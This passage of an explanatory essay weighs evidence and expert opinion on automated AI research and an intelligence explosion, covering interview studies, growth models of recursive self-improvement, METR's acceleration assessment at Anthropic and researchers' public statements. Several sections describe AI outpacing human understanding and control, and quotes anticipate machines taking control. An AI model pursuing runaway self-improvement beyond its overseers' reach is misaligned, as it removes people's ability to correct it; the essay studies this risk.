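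Jürgen Schmidhuber was similarly confident in Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he called rapid self-modification likely in "the next few decades", mostly because some of his own work seemed close to achieving it. His examples included the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would be useful. Today's leading systems work quite differently, so his reason is less convincing now, whether or not his forecast proves right. He also told Kruel that most people in the field did not think AI risk was relevant yet.

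The reasons people gave are more useful than their numbers. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, thought there was an even chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science and programming by 2030. But he was not convinced that it could then make itself vastly superhuman in an intelligence explosion, and said every version of that argument relied on wrong or unsupported assumptions.

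Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona took almost the opposite position. He was "quite sure" that anything able to read with understanding would become vastly more productive within days, weeks or months. This did not worry him because he thought this ability was still a long way off. AI systems can now read a long document and answer difficult questions about it, but they did not transform themselves within months of learning to do this. Either Cohen was wrong about what would follow, or these systems still lack the kind of understanding he had in mind.

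William Uther, another of Kruel's interviewees, asked whether a laboratory with 50 researchers has more than human intelligence. If it doesn't, he said, AI may never have much more than human intelligence either. If it does, he asked, why haven't laboratories designed smarter laboratories, which then designed even smarter ones, in a runaway process? He acknowledged that this might already be happening.

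J. Storrs Hall's answers suggest a reply to Uther. Hall said that the way to do better than one human-level AI is to make 20,000 copies of it and organize them like Google or Apple. A laboratory can't copy its best scientist. But Hall also thought that scientific research depended mostly on resources for experiments and data gathering, so greater intelligence would not remove the bottleneck.

Kruel's interviews can't show how common any of these views were. Most of the people he wrote to never replied, and some who did asked him not to publish their answers. He also changed the questions as he went. Several people objected that "human-level" intelligence was meaningless, because computers were already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. He later asked about AI that matched or exceeded human ability, "perhaps unevenly", in a few named fields.

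### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found people through the literature and personal contacts, and recruited eight more through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The workshops covered subjects such as AI that writes code and models that improve without human supervision.

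The interviewers told participants that automated AI research meant AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, and that an intelligence explosion meant recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster until it no longer needs people. The first definition is easy to meet, and a company that uses AI to write much of its training code arguably meets it already.

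Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

The views of those 11 are consistent, because most of the worries participants described do not require an explosion. In 18 transcripts, people said that automated research would make other AI risks worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. For example, a company might need two years to build a safeguard against people using its models to make biological weapons, and expect its models to be capable of helping with that in three years. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the models would have the ability in 18 months, six months before the safeguard was ready, unless automation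 also sped up the work on safety.

Concentration of power came up in just six transcripts, as did the loss of jobs or human relevance. Field and colleagues say in their abstract that power concentration was one of the two concerns participants raised most often, but the counts in the body of the paper are more reliable.

### What the participants expected

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI would first make programmers faster, then handle parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. At that last stage, a professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove people from the process.

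Several participants tracked progress along this path with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long software tasks would take a person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. One frontier lab researcher thought this length was doubling every four months and that another five doublings would bring it to 40 hours, about a working week. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027.

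Participants disagreed about whether progress would continue smoothly all the way to full automation. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. Skeptics thought this would take a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste.

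Fifteen participants, including both optimists and skeptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two instead thought the main difficulty was checking ideas, because an AI system can easily produce thousands of proposals, but somebody or something has to work out which few are worth the computing time. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Even people with decades of experience are bad at spotting exceptional ideas in advance.

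Though skeptical that AI would have original ideas, the same student expected it to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, which would speed up AI research a good deal. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five, but some participants saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more.

Field and colleagues are inconsistent about how many participants rejected recursive self-improvement altogether. They write in one place that only two clearly dismissed the idea, and in another that all but one acknowledged the possibility. Field's essay goes further and says the interviewees do not disagree about whether it is possible. The difference between one and two people hardly matters, but these numbers depend on somebody's interpretation of long and sometimes ambiguous conversations.

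Field developed the themes alone, and nobody else independently coded the interviews to check the counts. For the study's charts, including the one on how seriously participants took the risk, the AI model Claude sorted each transcript into a category. Another reader might have counted 17 or 22 worried participants.

The choice of participants matters more, because recruitment favored people who already knew the subject. Field and colleagues sought a range of opinions, including contrarian ones, but 157 of the people they invited did not take part, so the 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field.

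### Frontier labs and universities

All seven participants who worked at frontier labs had thought about automated research and said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues. One was impressed that their company's leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

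Most researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated research, while academics' views varied more and several saw major obstacles. Participants said that their colleagues tended to think as they did.

A former employee of a frontier lab said that staff remember what the models were like two and four years ago, and that they also remember the arguments that progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Academics can read about the same progress, but usually only after the company has released the model.

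People who had left the labs also had first-hand experience, but they had mixed views on whether the path was clear. This suggests that first-hand experience is not the whole explanation. However, there were only four of them, and doubts about where the technology was heading could have been one of their reasons for leaving.

Participants from the labs said that "deep believers" often move there from universities. Field writes that the companies also offer enormous salaries and research budgets. To the extent that believers move and doubters stay, the gap between lab and university researchers reflects what people thought before they joined, so lab employees' confidence is weaker evidence that they have seen something others haven't.

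More skeptical participants pointed out that frontier labs depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. This is a good reason to discount company announcements, but a weaker reason to discount these interviews, because the participants were anonymous and had little to gain by promoting their employers. Field also thinks many of the believers are sincere. The incentive could still influence them indirectly, because people who spend every day at a company that needs to promise rapid progress may come to expect it.

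**Academic culture.** AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer reviewers reward criticism. One professor described skepticism as part of the culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A frontier lab researcher had the impression that academics feared losing funding if they talked about the idea.

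The doctoral student's account is more persuasive because it comes from someone inside a university. If it is typical, some academics may be keeping quiet to protect their reputations, so their silence is poor evidence that they reject the argument. However, the 2022 survey of language researchers gave no sign of a large group keeping quiet about their worries, though it had no question about an intelligence explosion.

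Some participants do not fit the pattern. The professor who described academic skepticism saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. The frontier lab researcher who praised the company's internal discussions rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day, and expected much more gradual progress. The groups had only seven and nine people, so two or three exceptions make a large difference.

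### China and Europe

Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread skepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". The professor had also raised the subject on the social network Weibo, where people did not think an explosion was possible. Most Weibo users are not AI researchers, so their reaction is weak evidence of what researchers think.

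Several European participants, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar doubts. One doctoral student contrasted these doubts with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons speculative, since they rest on a few people's impressions of their colleagues. Still, they are a reason not to assume that opinion at a handful of mostly American companies represents the whole field.

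### Whether outsiders will see it happen

Participants also discussed whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or expected some mixture, such as a company selling a weaker version and keeping the strongest model for its own researchers.

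The most common reason people gave for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors, which came up in 12 transcripts. In 10 transcripts, people said that computing power would be worth more for the company's own research than for serving customers. By contrast, a startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive, because the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

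If the ten are right, the divide between labs and universities could widen, because academics would be judging the pace of progress from models increasingly far behind the ones lab employees used every day. A university researcher could reason well from the public evidence and still have a badly outdated view of that progress.

Participants agreed about the risk but not about what to do. They were split over red lines, which are thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger behind it. The rule "No AI may improve itself" covers the danger but is hard to define, while a particular score on a coding test is easy to check but might mean very little.

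Field and colleagues say in the abstract that almost all participants favored measures to make companies more open about what they are doing, but only five clearly said they preferred such measures to fixed thresholds, often without the interviewer asking.

### Smaller studies and Field's second thoughts

Field and colleagues describe two earlier interview studies. In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research organization Epoch AI about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson presented five researchers with a scenario in which AI had fully automated AI research, then asked where the bottlenecks would be and what would speed up. Both studies explored how automation might work, and with 13 participants in total, they cannot show how many researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

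Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an unnamed study, based on interviews with AI researchers, that estimated a speed-up in progress of between two and 20 times. Five years of advances would take two and a half years at the low end and three months at the high end, and only the high end looks like an intelligence explosion. Leibowich told Transformer that what scares him most is that companies are openly trying to automate AI research and might succeed.

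In August 2026, about a year after the interviews, Field wrote that the disagreement over recursive self-improvement is about "recursive", not "self-improvement". His interviewees accepted that AI can help develop AI, but they disagreed about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, leading to runaway progress, and about how soon that might happen.

Field's distinction also shows a problem with the AI Impacts question about the intelligence explosion, because one answer had to cover both the feedback loop and a more than tenfold speed-up. A researcher who expected automated research to make progress five times faster would have to reject the combined argument, and readers could then mistake them for someone who expected little to change.

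Field thought interest in the subject was growing in universities too, and mentioned a 2026 conference workshop on recursive self-improvement. (In his essay he places it at ICLR, but he and his colleagues had earlier placed it at ICML.) A workshop at a major conference suggests that the topic has become more respectable, since its organizers had to persuade other researchers that it deserved a place. But people may attend because they want to build self-improving AI, without worrying about an intelligence explosion or even expecting one.

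After 25 interviews, Field himself remains uncertain what recursive self-improvement would look like, but he found the case for worry "harder to dismiss than when I started". He recommends that the US government hold public hearings, track the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and fund research on verifying international agreements. He reasons that these preparations would cost little if runaway improvement doesn't happen.

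## Published arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Field's interviewees disagreed about whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Researchers have also published arguments on both sides for years. They now have some data, although companies hold much of the most informative evidence.

### Chollet's essay and the replies

In November 2017 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of the programming library Keras, published the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialized for a situation. Octopuses and people, for example, are each intelligent in ways that suit their own lives, so he thought it made little sense to imagine a mind that becomes more and more intelligent in general. He also argued that most human ability comes from civilization, including language, books, tools and other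 people, so a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. Grace made a similar point in 2022 with her example of the Stone Age genius.

Chollet's most concrete argument was that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that make later science easier, but he thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grew exponentially. Discoveries get harder to make, and larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination and training. He expected self-improving AI to meet the same obstacles.

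Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known reply just over a week later. He argued that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem, but that the real world has enough structure for one kind of mind to do well at a great many of them. For example, people reached the Moon even though human brains evolved without any need for spaceflight.

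The usual reply to the argument about science, which Yudkowsky had developed in earlier writing, is that science improved scientists' knowledge and instruments over the centuries but left the scientists themselves about as clever as before. If AI did the research, the researchers would improve too. This difference makes the history of science a poor guide to what would happen, but it doesn't show that the researchers would improve faster than the problems got harder. In 2017 neither side had measurements that could settle this.

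### The case in 2026

Chan and colleagues published a much more detailed version of the argument in September 2026. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Another author, Eric Horvitz, set up the 2009 panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

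The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an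 expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it covers only labor, not the computing power the researchers would need for their experiments.

Feedback loops in which a technology helps improve itself are common. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, but this has not led to runaway improvement in chips. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could take over a growing share of the research itself, so each advance would speed up more of the process than the one before.

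They name four frictions that could stop this:

- **Diminishing returns:** researchers make the easy discoveries first, and adding more researchers leads to duplicated work.
- **Compute and data:** experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- **Hard-to-automate tasks:** the parts of research that AI can't do could hold up everything else.
- **Slow processes:** some steps, such as long training runs, take time however clever the researchers are.

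Chan and colleagues call the evidence that AI could overcome these frictions "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but they think it is consistent with an intelligence explosion. They also think gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but are probably getting close.

### Diminishing returns

Whether diminishing returns would stop the loop depends on the returns to research effort (*r*), the number of times software capability doubles each time total research input doubles.

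To see why 1 is the important value, suppose that the software level *S* equals total research input *R* raised to the power *r*:

*S* = *R*^*r*

Suppose also that AI does all the research, so new input arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. Doubling *S* requires total input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). At *r* = 1.2 that factor is 1.78, so each doubling needs 1.78 times as much new input as the last one. But the workforce is twice as productive, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last (1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89). At *r* = 0.8 the factor is 2.38, and each doubling takes about 19% more time than the last.

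If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Third | 17.0 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Fifth | 24.0 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth | 57.1 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

Ten doublings take a little over six years at *r* = 1.2 and almost 25 years at *r* = 0.8. A small error in *r* therefore changes the forecast a lot, especially when *r* is near 1.

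The best available estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues cite. Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, they produced central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

The ranges also don't account for some problems with the method. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses anyone in a neighboring field whose work helped. Their data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones otherwise. With a fixed stock of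 chips, *r* could be lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

Chan and colleagues use a more flexible model for their own forecast. In it, *r* is λ divided by β, where λ is how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

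That value of λ is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make progress about 2.6 times faster, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than a doubling. Ord describes λ as at most 1 in the economic model that this work builds on. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would slow very slightly instead of exploding. This check is rough, because changing λ would probably change the best estimate of β. Still, the five-week figure depends heavily on λ being above 1, which nobody has explained.

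### Compute and data

Eleven of Field's interviews mentioned limited computing power, and the published evidence on it is divided. If frontier training runs became ten times larger, and researchers needed experiments ten times larger to learn anything useful about them, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run only a tenth as many experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that a software-driven explosion would be impossible under those conditions. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they would make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same factor.

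Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues say that only more data can settle the question, and most of the relevant data belong to the companies.

The supply of internet text for training models is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research also suits this approach because an agent can change training code and measure the result, whereas in biology a model may have to wait for laboratory results. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, a system might remain weak at tasks where nobody has a clear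 way to score the answers.

### Slow processes and infinite growth

In the example with *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about nine years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and several economic models of self-improving AI produce one. Ord argued in August 2026 that a singularity is harder to get than these models imply.

The models treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in that time. If every round takes at least a day, a year has at most 365 rounds, and finite gains from 365 rounds can't add up to infinity.

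Growth could still get faster and faster. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, it would never reach a singularity, though someone used to the economic models might expect it to. He thinks this kind of growth becomes the default form of an intelligence explosion once researchers take the generation time into account.

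Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth, but a minimum generation time also limits ordinary, finite acceleration. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a frontier training run can currently take three months or more. At that pace, software quality would double about six times during a single run. Either the new model would have to be about 64 times better than the last, or most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention some such changes, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but say it is unclear how much improvement they can produce.

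Ord considers it most plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate once the time between AI generations can't fall any further, and finally level off near some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made progress ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring a decade of advances.

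### Can agents do open-ended research?

The calculations above assume that AI can do all of the research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether it can, using "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions by human researchers, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

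One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credits for experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly for logistical problems. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors' own, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal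 existed, which Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

They had also received plenty of warning. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but continued in the same direction.

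This supports the many interviewees who told Field that having good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out, although here the AI mostly had trouble deciding which ideas to keep. Deciding that also looks like the kind of hard-to-automate task Chan and colleagues worry about. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. They also say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a lot.

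Chan and colleagues cite a more favorable result, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues report that the developers of one such system submitted three papers, and one passed. They also consider peer review a weak test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

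### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the feedback loop directly. During the 11-week assessment, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

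Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

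Whether AI progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved steadily when measured by Elo rating, the usual scale for chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, and a doubled slope on one index of AI capability could be a larger or smaller change on another.

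METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which is the most important estimate for the feedback loop and the most disputed. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the company would also have bought more compute for experiments, since its researchers could now use it. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labor alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is included.

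AI would still be an indirect cause if companies bought the chips because of it. But the distinction matters because a loop that needs more chips in every round can't run faster than companies can get them.

Another possible cause is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models don't explain METR's result very well, since the first ones came out in 2024, during the slower period METR used for comparison.

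Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on one of its most important findings, that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns seemed likely to prevent further acceleration. METR is more credible here than a company's own announcement would be, because it took no payment from Anthropic and said openly what kind of material was missing.

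### Anthropic's own figures

In measurements published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. That is a very large increase for five months, though still far from full automation. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic's figures on code are better known and harder to interpret. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, and that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines per quarter as in early 2023. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what the eightfold increase implies if other work limits how much code people can use. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code and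 half deciding what to build, and AI made the writing instantaneous, they could spend all their time deciding but use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase would mean either that the deciding had sped up too or that much of the extra code was worth less.

Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems, as classified by a language model, had risen from below 20% to 76% in eight months. Even when the solution to a coding problem is unclear, people can usually check whether the finished program works. The failed papers in the shadow evaluations had no such test, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

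Reactions to these figures varied. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expected "a longer journey" than Anthropic did, and Matthew Barnett pointed to bottlenecks in data and compute. DeepLearning.AI itself called the potential for recursive self-improvement "distant", but it was responding to a company's account of its own productivity, months before METR published its assessment.

Anthropic may have publicly understated how much AI speeds up its research. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, if AI plausibly caused the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated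 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

### A possibility or a forecast

METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures mainly concern the first half of the mechanism, in which AI enlarges the research workforce. This is now happening at one company, and progress there has sped up at the same time. The shadow evaluations concern tasks that are hard to automate, and suggest that in the summer of 2026 AI still lacked the judgment to abandon a bad idea.

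None of these measurements shows what *r* would be under full automation, because people still direct most of the research and computing power keeps growing. A doubled pace is consistent with both *r* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.8. Ord warns that even good measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Compounding is the second half of the mechanism, and Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about it in 2017.

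People who know the subject well have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI. Before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved all but one. The group's median estimate was a 30% chance that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither came close. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for the year.

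The possibility of an intelligence explosion is therefore close to obvious. Both halves of the mechanism are easy to understand, the first is already visible, and no published argument shows that the second must fail. Chollet's essay gave good reasons to expect friction, but not to expect that friction would always prevent an explosion.

The forecast of an intelligence explosion is not at all obvious. It requires *r* to stay above 1 for many doublings, experiments to remain affordable, training to get much quicker and agents to acquire better judgment, and the evidence on each of these is thin or secret. A researcher can accept every measurement published so far and still expect AI to make progress three times faster and then run short of chips.

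## Public statements by prominent researchers

Few people can work out for themselves whether *r* will stay above 1, so many rely on public statements by famous researchers, who disagree sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end humanity, while LeCun says this doesn't worry him at all.

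### Early warnings and dismissals

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that once machines had started to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was forecasting the machines' abilities and did not explain why their goals would differ from ours.

By 2015, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was trying to persuade his colleagues that AI could be dangerous. He compared AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of their job. To people who thought the danger was centuries away, he replied that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reason not to say "never", but it doesn't show that any particular technology is close.

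Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal in 2015, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was about timing, since Mars could become overcrowded one day but nobody lives there yet. The comparison doesn't address the alignment argument, and it works only if the danger would approach slowly, as overcrowding on Mars would over generations. People might have only months to respond to an intelligence explosion.

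Journalists often quoted Ng and LeCun as evidence that real AI researchers were not worried. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in 2015 with a list of eminent researchers who had publicly taken extreme risk or a coming "singularity" seriously. The list included Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

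The list disproved the claim that no real experts were concerned, but the people on it held quite different views. Sutton said future AIs "will not be under our control" and thought ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. David McAllester, also on the list, expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and to give researchers time to experiment.

Alexander thought the two sides were closer than the news suggested. They mainly disagreed about when to start preparing, since both believed at the time that human-level AI was far away and that banning AI research would be foolish, though they no longer agree on either point.

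### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

Hinton's main reason was that computers can share knowledge much faster than brains can. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by combining their internal settings, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through language. He also noticed that large models knew far more than any person despite having many fewer connections than a human brain, so he suspected that their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

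Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

Both men were questioning the value of their own life's work, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. However, they had mostly changed their minds about how soon very capable AI would arrive. Neither had found a new reason to think such AI would have bad goals, so their change of mind is better evidence about the pace of progress than about the alignment argument.

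On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) notes that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists: Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but LeCun and Ng did not.

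The statement is so short that people could sign it for very different reasons. It doesn't mention misaligned goals or self-improvement, and it gives no probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus, could sincerely sign it. The statement is strong evidence that many leading researchers consider the risk a priority, but it does little to show that they accept any one of the basic arguments.

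### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the six-month pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

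Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The last three signatures show how widely the worry had spread, but they don't strengthen the scientific case. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed in 2023 but did not sign this time.

The executives who did not sign this statement may still have meant what they signed in 2023. Commercial interest is an obvious explanation for not signing, since their companies were trying to build the thing this statement would ban. But they may have believed that extinction is a real risk and also that a ban would be impossible to enforce or would let a less careful developer take the lead, and their missing signatures do not show which of these reasons applied.

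### September 2026

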